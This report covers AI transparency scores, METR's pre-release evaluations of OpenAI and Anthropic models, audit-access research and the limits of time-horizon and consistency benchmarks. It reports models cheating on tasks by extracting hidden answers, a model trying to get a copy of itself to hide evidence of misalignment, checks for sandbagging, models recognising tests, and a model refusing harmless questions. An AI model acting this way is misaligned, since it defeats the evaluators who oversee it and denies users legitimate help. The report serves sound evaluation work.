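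IBM and Writer were also the only companies to say how much computing power they had used for their final training run. Companies disclosed least about the models that had probably used the most computing power. Google said the number, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, replies that companies already know the figure and could publish it now. Google's worry has some merit, and IBM may have less to lose, since it put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, a small fraction of what the most capable models cost.

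Companies also disclose little about what happens once people use their models. None gives detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model. The company Writer got a full score for usage data even though it said it lacks key information about how its business customers use its models, presumably helped by the rule that gives credit for admitting such gaps. Anthropic has published more than most, including an analysis of a million consumer conversations.

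Some developers also publish accounts of misuse. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic disclosed threats it had disrupted, including a system for monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Outsiders could hardly have learned of Anthropic's part in this any other way. But Anthropic decides which cases to publish, so readers can't use them to estimate how common such misuse is.

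### Do the leading developers disclose less?

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI were probably the most capable developers in the 2025 edition. They averaged 34 points, against 44 for the other nine. Without IBM, the others' average drops to 37 and most of the gap disappears, so the scores are weak evidence that more capable developers are less transparent.

Other factors could explain the gap. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, perhaps because business customers ask harder questions before they buy. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that did not, and neither Anthropic nor xAI wrote one. The researchers scored 13 companies and did not choose them at random, so nobody can separate the effect of capability from the effects of customer type and self-reporting.

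OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on computing power but much better than average on risks and safeguards. They seem to disclose little about their methods but a fair amount about their models' dangers, and safety assessors need the information about dangers more. xAI scored zero on both risks and safeguards, so this is not true of every leading developer.

Changes in scores over time don't clearly support the idea that companies become more secretive as they become more valuable. OpenAI, the world's most valuable private company when the 2025 edition came out, lost 13 points between 2023 and 2025, while Anthropic, one of the fastest-growing companies in history, gained 10.

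### What a perfect score would leave out

EleutherAI, a research group that builds openly available models, objected that the first edition mostly measured how well a company documents a commercial product. The group's critics re-scored BLOOM-Z, an open research model, at 85, while the highest official score was 54. Some of them had worked on BLOOM-Z and so were not neutral, but they did find facts in its documentation that the index's researchers had missed. They also warned that companies would hire people to write whatever earned points.

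IBM, which scored 95, illustrates how hard it is to tell whether this has happened. Wan and colleagues note that nearly all of its answers copy the format of the example answers they had sent out. But IBM also earned points on six indicators where no other company did, so it released real information too. Wan and colleagues say the Stanford centre's industry partnerships with IBM and Google did not influence the scores.

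A more basic limitation is that the researchers check whether a company has made a sufficiently specific statement, but don't inspect its servers to see whether the statement is true. Critics of the index at EleutherAI argue that without a model's weights and training data, many claims about it are "unverifiable beyond the word of the organization which owns it". In 2025 only IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. Even then, readers have to check which model a result applies to. Wan and colleagues assessed Granite 3.3, but the risk scores they quote from IBM's report are for Granite 3.0.

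Readers can also learn little about any particular danger from a high score. Only ten of the 100 indicators concern risks and the safeguards built into the model, so a company could fail all ten and still score 90. Someone who wanted to know whether a model could help an amateur attack a power grid would learn more from one well-documented test than from the other 90 points. The scores may not cover any stronger model that staff already use internally.

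Some researchers are looking for ways to check companies' statements without exposing their secrets. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting where more than 100 people discussed the options. One was the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a developer might use one to prove a claim about how it trained a model while keeping the model's design secret.

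Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that developers increasingly share information privately, and that recent laws and voluntary commitments encourage this. The public could then learn less about AI systems while a few assessors learn more, particularly those whom developers invite to test models before release.

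## Testing a model before release: METR and OpenAI, 2025 to 2026

METR evaluated GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI gave METR three weeks with the model and confidential information about the model's training. METR takes no payment for such work, though it accepts access and free use of models from developers, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. METR has since tested several stronger models, often with more information from the developer, but has found it harder to draw firm conclusions from the tests themselves.

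### What METR asked about GPT-5

METR assessed whether GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe by acting on its own. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, and unlikely to be able to seriously mislead its developers about its abilities, sabotage their work, or keep copies of itself running outside anyone's control. METR thought these conclusions held "with some margin" and would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5.

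Most of METR's own evidence came from software tasks that the model had to complete by itself. GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 was wide, from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, but METR considered even this level of ability far too low for the dangers it had in mind. GPT-5 was nearing the limit of what the test could measure, but METR found at least seven tasks that it never completed and was confident that these failures came from limits on its ability, not faults in the tests.

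These failures would have meant little if GPT-5 had been underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI therefore let METR read the model's reasoning text in some of the tests. METR used another OpenAI model, o4-mini, to check 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the check did catch many cases of cheating, so it could evidently detect some kinds of bad behaviour. METR's staff also read some runs and saw that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was in a test. They conceded that a sufficiently capable model could have fooled them, but thought GPT-5 was not nearly capable enough.

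### The assurance checklist

METR couldn't test how OpenAI had trained the model, so it listed the assumptions its conclusions depended on and asked OpenAI about each one. METR called this an "assurance checklist". The system card summarises some of the answers.

| What METR needed to be true | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training had not taught GPT-5 to hide information or otherwise made the results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct pressure on the model to disguise bad intentions in its reasoning text |
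| GPT-5 was not much better than earlier models at sandbagging or sabotage | Its abilities fitted the trend expected from the growth in training compute, and there was no particular reason to think its reasoning text was harder to monitor than METR assumed |
| OpenAI's researchers had no evidence that conflicted with METR's results | They knew of nothing that directly contradicted the main results, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance |

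METR therefore based its view of what GPT-5 could do mainly on tests. Even for this, it relied on OpenAI a little, because better supporting software can greatly improve a model's results, as it did with GPT-4 Turbo.

METR's view that GPT-5 was not hiding anything depended much more on what OpenAI told it. Innocent-looking reasoning text is reassuring only if training has not taught the model to leave out incriminating thoughts, and METR had no independent way to check that. The claim that the conclusions would hold for a slightly better model also relied partly on OpenAI's statement that GPT-5's abilities were on trend.

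The written answers were still useful. METR said the background information gave it much higher confidence than in earlier pre-release evaluations. Answering specific questions may also help a company discover a problem it had overlooked, and written answers leave a record if the company lies. But an unverified checklist offers little protection against a company willing to deceive its assessor.

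The public also had less evidence than METR did. METR's Lucas Sato said the published report left out some of the checklist's wording, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August, six days before publication. Sato said these omissions did not affect the conclusions.

METR's most important reservation, shared by Apollo Research, was that a test shortly before release comes too late for dangers from internal use or theft of the weights. The margin in METR's conclusions therefore mattered, because a finding that also covers the next modest improvement can provide some reassurance before the next model exists. In November 2025, METR relied on its earlier finding when it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk step up from GPT-5. METR estimated that the new model could complete tasks of about 2 hours 42 minutes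 half the time, and believed that nothing critical to risk had changed in its architecture, its training incentives or the tools and access it had.

### Stronger models, less certain results

OpenAI gave METR somewhat better access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 than it had to GPT-5. It provided the model's raw reasoning text, a guide to setting up its software for running the model as an agent, updated answers to a questionnaire, and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one with fewer safeguards. Even so, METR (2026) did not get a measurement of the model's ability that it considered robust.

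The main problem was cheating, which GPT-5.6 Sol did more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a task length of about 11 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. When METR excluded the runs with cheating, it lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks and got an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

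METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It therefore relied more on OpenAI than it had in 2025, when it answered the same question mostly with its own tests.

METR also drew some comfort from the model's bad behaviour. OpenAI had reported internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that a company able to catch misbehaviour this obvious would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. The argument is reasonable but fragile, since it assumes that worse behaviour would be about as visible. METR said it would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It thought ordinary pre-release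 testing could not settle this, since such testing lacks deep access to a company's internal systems.

OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions or tone, but warned readers not to mistake the evaluation for "robust formal oversight".

METR ran into similar difficulties with Anthropic's models. In a quick evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's ability, and couldn't find one. It said it would need more hard tasks to find the limit by testing alone. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, METR (2026) relied primarily on information about this and earlier models, and used its own tests as a supplement. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview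 with a staff member.

Later that month METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5. It asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model (METR, 2026). The second question is about the company, and an assessor couldn't learn how fast Anthropic's researchers had been working by prompting the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It adds that external testing was consistent with this finding, which is a weaker claim than saying the testing confirmed it. METR had said that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that it had not assessed the model's alignment. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

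| | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks | Not stated | 10 business days |
| Access | API, with reasoning text in some tests; checklist answers | API, with raw reasoning text; "railfree" version; questionnaire answers, benchmark scores and incident reports | API, used for five tasks |
| Conclusion | Three dangers unlikely, with some margin | No robust measurement, but full automation of AI research not considered possible | According to Anthropic, external findings consistent with no sustained doubling of the pace |

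OpenAI gave METR more to work with in 2026 than in 2025, so the table doesn't show a steady loss of access. The shorter period for Opus 5.5 came from a different company, and ten business days is still longer than outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Even with better access, METR clearly became less able to estimate the upper limit of what a model could do, because the tasks had become too easy and models cheated on them.

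### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some other testers now had far less time with models before release than they once had, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers often had to share one rate-limited API connection, and they soon hit their usage caps and couldn't finish large evaluations before the release. Axios did not say how many testers had these problems, so its report shows that very short tests happen but not that they are typical.

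Testing has also become more expensive. Longer tasks use more computing power, and realistic tests may need costly materials. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity test that would require models to exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, Canal said, the company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

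Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed most of these problems on testers' dependence on companies' goodwill. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. The contracts are usually private, so the public can't easily tell whether an evaluator chose a narrow test or had to accept one.

Models may also change during or after a test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as a company adjusts the model or the software around it. They want assessors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw the finding automatically when they no longer apply.

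METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the model's release on 9 November, and elsewhere called the version it tested "Model 3 Early". Testing early gave Anthropic more time to respond to anything METR found, but it also left more time for the model to change. METR directed readers to a newer assessment based on much more internal information.

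### Can more computing replace deeper access?

If developers refuse to open up their models, assessors might compensate by asking more questions or using more computing power to analyse the answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests how well this works.

They chose a property to audit and a way to score the auditor's accuracy, then trained a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it could use, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it had. They call the number of parameters "compute", so the term refers to the power of the auditor's analysis, not the computation needed to run the audited model. They retrained the probe for every combination of these three resources, tried different designs, and looked for combinations that gave equally good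 results. If an auditor with little access and many queries did as well as one with deep access and few queries, queries could replace access.

They applied this method to three tasks:

- **Measuring unfairness.** The probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, |average for group A − average for group B|. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with gaps of various sizes for this purpose.
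- **Detecting manipulated answers.** A dishonest developer sometimes replaced a model's real answer with its answer to a different input. The probe had to spot the swaps, using 1,500 small models.
- **Detecting lies.** The probe judged whether replies from four openly available language models, with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters, were lies.

For the detection tasks they used AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen bad answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For unfairness they measured the average error in the estimated gap.

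| Task | Effect of deeper access | Effect of more queries | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring unfairness | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with medium or large probes | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Detecting manipulated answers | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.7 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Detecting lies | The first internal layer adds 0.13 on average | Adds about 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

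More computing can substitute for deeper access when the outputs already contain the evidence. Unfairness is a difference between averages of a model's outputs, so an auditor with 100 queries and a large probe estimated it accurately without looking inside the model. With only a few queries, neither more computing nor deeper access could help much, because the averages were uncertain.

More computing power can't replace access when the outputs lack the necessary evidence. An auditor who saw only a yes-or-no answer could not tell whether the developer had swapped it, however many queries or parameters the auditor had, because the answer looked normal. Seeing the model's raw score and internal layers helped because they contained traces of the input that had actually produced the answer.

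Lie detection was in between. Probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with 100 transcripts and one internal layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they reached 0.98. Further layers added almost nothing, so an auditor may not need complete access to get most of the benefit. But the models differed a lot. In Mistral's model, deeper layers continued to provide useful information, and more transcripts could make up for missing internal access.

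These results came from one kind of lie, in which the models were instructed to deceive. With full access and the most data, probes averaged 0.99 on this kind but only 0.67 on kinds absent from their training data. One of those kinds was a model changing its answer because the user had hinted at harmful intent, and there the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. More training data often made performance on unfamiliar kinds slightly worse, probably because the probes had learned details specific to the lies in that data. An assessor with deep access could therefore be confident but wrong if the model's deception differs from the kind the assessor has studied.

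The study's numbers don't apply directly to testing a model like GPT-5. Two of the three tasks used tiny models with five inputs each, and Goyal and colleagues knew the right answers in advance, which real auditors don't. The researchers also note that better probes might do more with the same resources. But the broad distinction probably still applies. More runs on harder tasks would have helped METR measure what GPT-5 could do, but no number of runs could have confirmed what OpenAI said about the model's training.

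Goyal and colleagues suggest that companies and auditors could bargain over these resources. For example, an auditor could give up access to a model's internals in exchange for more queries. The usage caps that testers described to Axios limit the queries that a developer would offer in such a trade.

### What short tests find, and why developers limit them

A short test can still reveal a dangerous ability. In a brief test of Claude Mythos 5, METR found that the model could complete tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could do. Before GPT-5's release, the research group FAR.AI spent 80 hours over one week attacking its safeguards against biological misuse. FAR.AI found several partial weaknesses and one general technique that bypassed some layers of protection, and OpenAI began fixing some of these problems.

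Reassuring results need more work to establish, because a few failures are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The security firm Pattern Labs tested GPT-5 on simulated cyberattacks. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and Pattern Labs concluded that it would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. If those four were a random sample of hard challenges, a model able to solve 53% of all such challenges would still have had a 5% chance of failing all four.

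Developers also have good reasons to limit access. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders can use even an ordinary API to extract training data or train a competing model on the model's answers. METR considers it reasonable for developers to check reports for confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

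These concerns justify caution about a model's internals and about what assessors publish, but they are a weaker reason for very short tests. A trusted evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement would learn few extra trade secrets from another two weeks with the same API. Release schedules and computing costs are more likely reasons for the short tests, and a developer could address both by starting tests earlier and paying for more use.

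## When tests become too easy: METR's measure of task length

The task lengths that METR reported for GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are estimates of each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR introduced time horizons in March 2025, when models were reaching top scores on ordinary benchmarks so quickly that the scores soon no longer showed which model was better, a problem called saturation. Time horizons have no maximum, but estimating them requires tasks long enough for models to fail at, and by the spring of 2026 METR was running out of such tasks.

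### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in programming and AI research. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours, and the longest task takes 30 hours.

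Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, were timed as they attempted most of the tasks. METR took the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. Researchers estimated the length of another 21 tasks themselves. Each AI model then tried every task about eight times, and software marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

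Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and always lies between 0 and 1, to each model's successes against the logarithm of human time:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls each time t doubles. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the results. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half.

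For a model with a horizon of 16 hours and an illustrative β of 0.6, an 8-hour task is one doubling shorter than the horizon, so p is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6)), or about 65%. A 32-hour task is one doubling longer, so p is about 35%.

| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

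This model's 80% horizon is 3.2 hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), explains that a 16-hour horizon refers to work that would take a person 16 hours. People often think it means that a model can work alone for 16 hours, but models usually finish much faster than people. A company also couldn't hand over every task shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

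Time horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues trust this trend more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's estimate.

### Too few long tasks

METR learns the most from a task when the model has about an even chance of completing it. If the horizon in the example doubled from 16 to 32 hours, success on one-hour tasks would rise only from 92% to 95%, while success on 16-hour tasks would rise from 50% to 65%. Statisticians measure how much each task contributes by p × (1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. At the 16-hour horizon, this is 0.25 for a 16-hour task but only 0.026 for a 15-minute task, so METR would need about ten 15-minute tasks to learn as much as it does from one 16-hour task.

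If β is known and each task gives one independent result, the standard error of the horizon, counted in doublings, is 1 / (β × √S), where S is the sum of p × (1 − p) over all the tasks. For a 16-hour horizon and tasks of about that length, this gives:

| Number of 16-hour tasks | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2 to 120 hours |
| 30 | 7 to 37 hours |
| 100 | 10 to 25 hours |

Real estimates are less certain than this because METR also has to estimate β, and because tasks of equal length can differ a lot in difficulty. The upper limit is the most uncertain, because once a model completes nearly every long task, its results fit a horizon of 50 hours almost as well as one of 20.

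METR (2026) acknowledged in a February progress report that the original tasks mostly took contractors 8 hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, had raised the number of tasks lasting at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. Adding long tasks helped narrow the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, whose upper limit fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

The improvement did not last. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the central figure literally. The model had solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time. According to the website Tokenfeed, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval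 from 8.5 to 55 hours.

These two intervals overlap almost completely, so METR could not tell from its tasks whether Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6 or only slightly more. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart of time horizons might soon be obsolete.

Adding tasks to a saturated test can also change the scores of models that have not changed. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes and reduced the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by more than half. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it accepted a small change in what it was measuring to get a better suite.

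### The November 2026 update

METR published a larger revision on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and in the rest of the title they describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than the originals.

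The longer tasks let METR measure models that the old suite could not. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's original chart showed a doubling every seven months, though Faisal and Newsroom America both give the figure as four, which is close to METR's January estimate for the period since 2023. For the period since 2024, METR's January estimate was 89 days, which is already shorter than 3.6 months, so the new figure isn't clear evidence of a further acceleration.

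At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. They would go from 40 hours to 167 hours, or one working month, in between seven and eight months. About the same amount of time passed between METR's March test of Mythos Preview and the November update. Assessors can evidently replace a test that has become too easy, but the new test may not stay useful for much longer than it took to build.

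The new range also relies on weaker evidence about how long tasks take people. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite and estimated the rest. The tasks added in November are longer still, and Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates too. If a task that METR estimates at 80 hours really takes people 40, METR would credit a model that completes it with a doubling it has not achieved, equivalent to 3.6 months of progress.

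#### Tasks that need judgment

Developers train models heavily on tasks that software can mark, such as code that either runs or doesn't. Much research can't be checked this way, so METR also tested models' judgment. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR staff considered none of the designs useful. The summary doesn't include how close the best designs came, so some may have needed only a little more work. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

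Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

A separate study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), found a similar weakness. Experienced AI safety researchers compared pairs of research proposals, and the study kept 92 pairs on which they tended to agree. It estimates that another human researcher would choose the preferred proposal 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten percentage points, so the model was clearly worse than the researchers but may not have been better than guessing.

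If models can't yet design useful evaluations, they can do little to relieve the shortage of hard tests. They may still help with routine work, such as reading transcripts.

### What a harder test costs

Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On the two suites with the longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, so METR had to fund roughly two attempts for each usable timing.

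This becomes very expensive as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that each task usually gets about four attempts. At that rate, thirty tasks that each take a working week would need about 4,800 hours, nearly twice the total for the original study. Thirty month-long tasks would need about 20,000 hours, or ten years of one person's full-time work. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that would cost about $2 million, not counting the cost of designing the tasks or running the models.

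METR has saved money by estimating more of the task lengths. About 12% of the tasks in the original study lacked human timings. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks in the January suite.

Some tests need expensive materials as well as time. For a harder cybersecurity test, EquiStamp would have to buy unpublished software flaws, because a model could have read about published ones. Using a flaw in a test may also make it unsuitable for later tests, because once the flaw becomes public, later models can learn about it in training.

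METR faces a similar problem with ordinary programming tasks. Any task that software can mark automatically can also be used for training, and developers train their models on enormous numbers of these tasks. METR's author argues that an evaluator would have to build more realistic ones than the developers do to avoid overestimating how well models do real work, which would be difficult for a non-profit.

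### What an hour on the scale means

METR's tasks come mostly from software and research, and its January note acknowledges that horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those on METR's tasks, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes.

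Even within AI research, METR's scale may overstate what models can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their own employees' use of AI. At 80% success, Naam's horizons for METR's scale are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam converted these horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than taking them directly from METR's tests, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.

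Part of the gap may also come from whose time is measured. Contractors given real problems from METR's own code took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A task that takes a newcomer 16 hours might therefore take an employee who knows the code one to three hours. If the companies' figures refer to their own staff's time, this could account for much of the 33-fold gap. Naam's practical point would still hold, because a company that reads METR's hours as hours of its experts' time will expect too much of the models.

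Kwa and colleagues checked whether progress was slower on messier tasks, which are less structured or give less feedback. Models performed worse on these than on tidy tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. Even the messiest tasks in the suite were fairly tidy compared with most jobs.

#### Equal steps in time, unequal steps in ability

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that nobody has a proper unit of AI ability. Successive doublings of a time horizon need not be equal improvements, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. Without such a unit, Lewis argues, nobody can tell whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling.

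Nguyen and Fithian found evidence of unequal steps in METR's data. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, fitting a flexible curve to the relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results held back from the analysis better than a version of METR's. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially when measured in human time.

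The timings are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with allowances for failed attempts, small samples and guessed task lengths. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but individual horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

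METR replies that the trend was always the main result. Horizons have grown by a factor of thousands, so even fairly large errors in human timings hardly affect the doubling time. But METR's author mentions a colleague's worry that consistently misjudging the long tasks could give a false picture of recent acceleration. That worry has become more serious since January, because recent progress has been mostly on the longest tasks, where human timings are scarcest.

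The reply is convincing for forecasting, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know about that particular model. The author admits to having no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Such uncertainty did little harm when every plausible value was far below the level that worried METR, as with GPT-5. It matters much more when the plausible values range from one working day to more than a week.

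### Testing for consistency

Assessors can sometimes learn more from easy questions by asking them repeatedly. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each testing the same skill with different details. The researchers, all at Google, asked each of 18 models every question six times.

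They report the usual single-try accuracy and a much stricter score, the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each (16 correct answers in all). If a model gets a question right on c of its six tries, the chance that four tries picked at random are all correct is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions. A question with five correct tries has a chance of 5/15, so one mistake in 24 answers cuts the family's score from 100% to 33%.

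| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% (±1.5) | 92.4% (±4.3) | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% (±1.5) | 86.9% (±5.2) | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% (±1.5) | 85.8% (±5.8) | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% (±2.2) | 73.7% (±7.3) | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% (±2.6) | 63.0% (±7.6) | 99.3% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency. As Kelly and colleagues acknowledge, much of that increase occurs because small error rates add up over 16 answers. The margins of error also grow roughly threefold, so the consistency score separates the two models only about one and a half times as clearly as the single-try score. That is a useful improvement, but much smaller than the raw numbers suggest, and the consistency score still can't rank the top three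 models with confidence.

A low score also doesn't always mean that a model is erratic, because about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Opus 5.5 lost 4.4 points by refusing harmless questions. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, so the results are less informative about models that work only with text. Because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, the scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. People also made mistakes, with a single person answering the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time.

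The relevant column depends on the danger. A hospital that uses a model to read labels needs it to be right every time. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success in 16 attempts, and the test is saturated on that measure. Testing for consistency is therefore more useful for assessing widely used systems than for answering METR's original question of how much a powerful model could do at its best.

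High reliability is also hard to measure on long tasks. A METR author estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and METR would have to put its 99% horizon at zero. Even with questions that take a person about a minute, Kelly and colleagues had to discard 115 of 251 families because of ambiguous wording, wrong answers and similar faults.

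## When models recognise a test: from GPT-5 to Claude Mythos 5.2

All of these tests, from METR's week-long tasks to Google's one-minute questions, are useful only if models behave in them roughly as they do elsewhere, and a model that recognises a test might behave differently. While METR was testing GPT-5 in 2025, the model's reasoning text identified one of the tasks as METR's. METR had thought GPT-5 was not nearly capable enough to fool it, but that becomes less reassuring as models improve.

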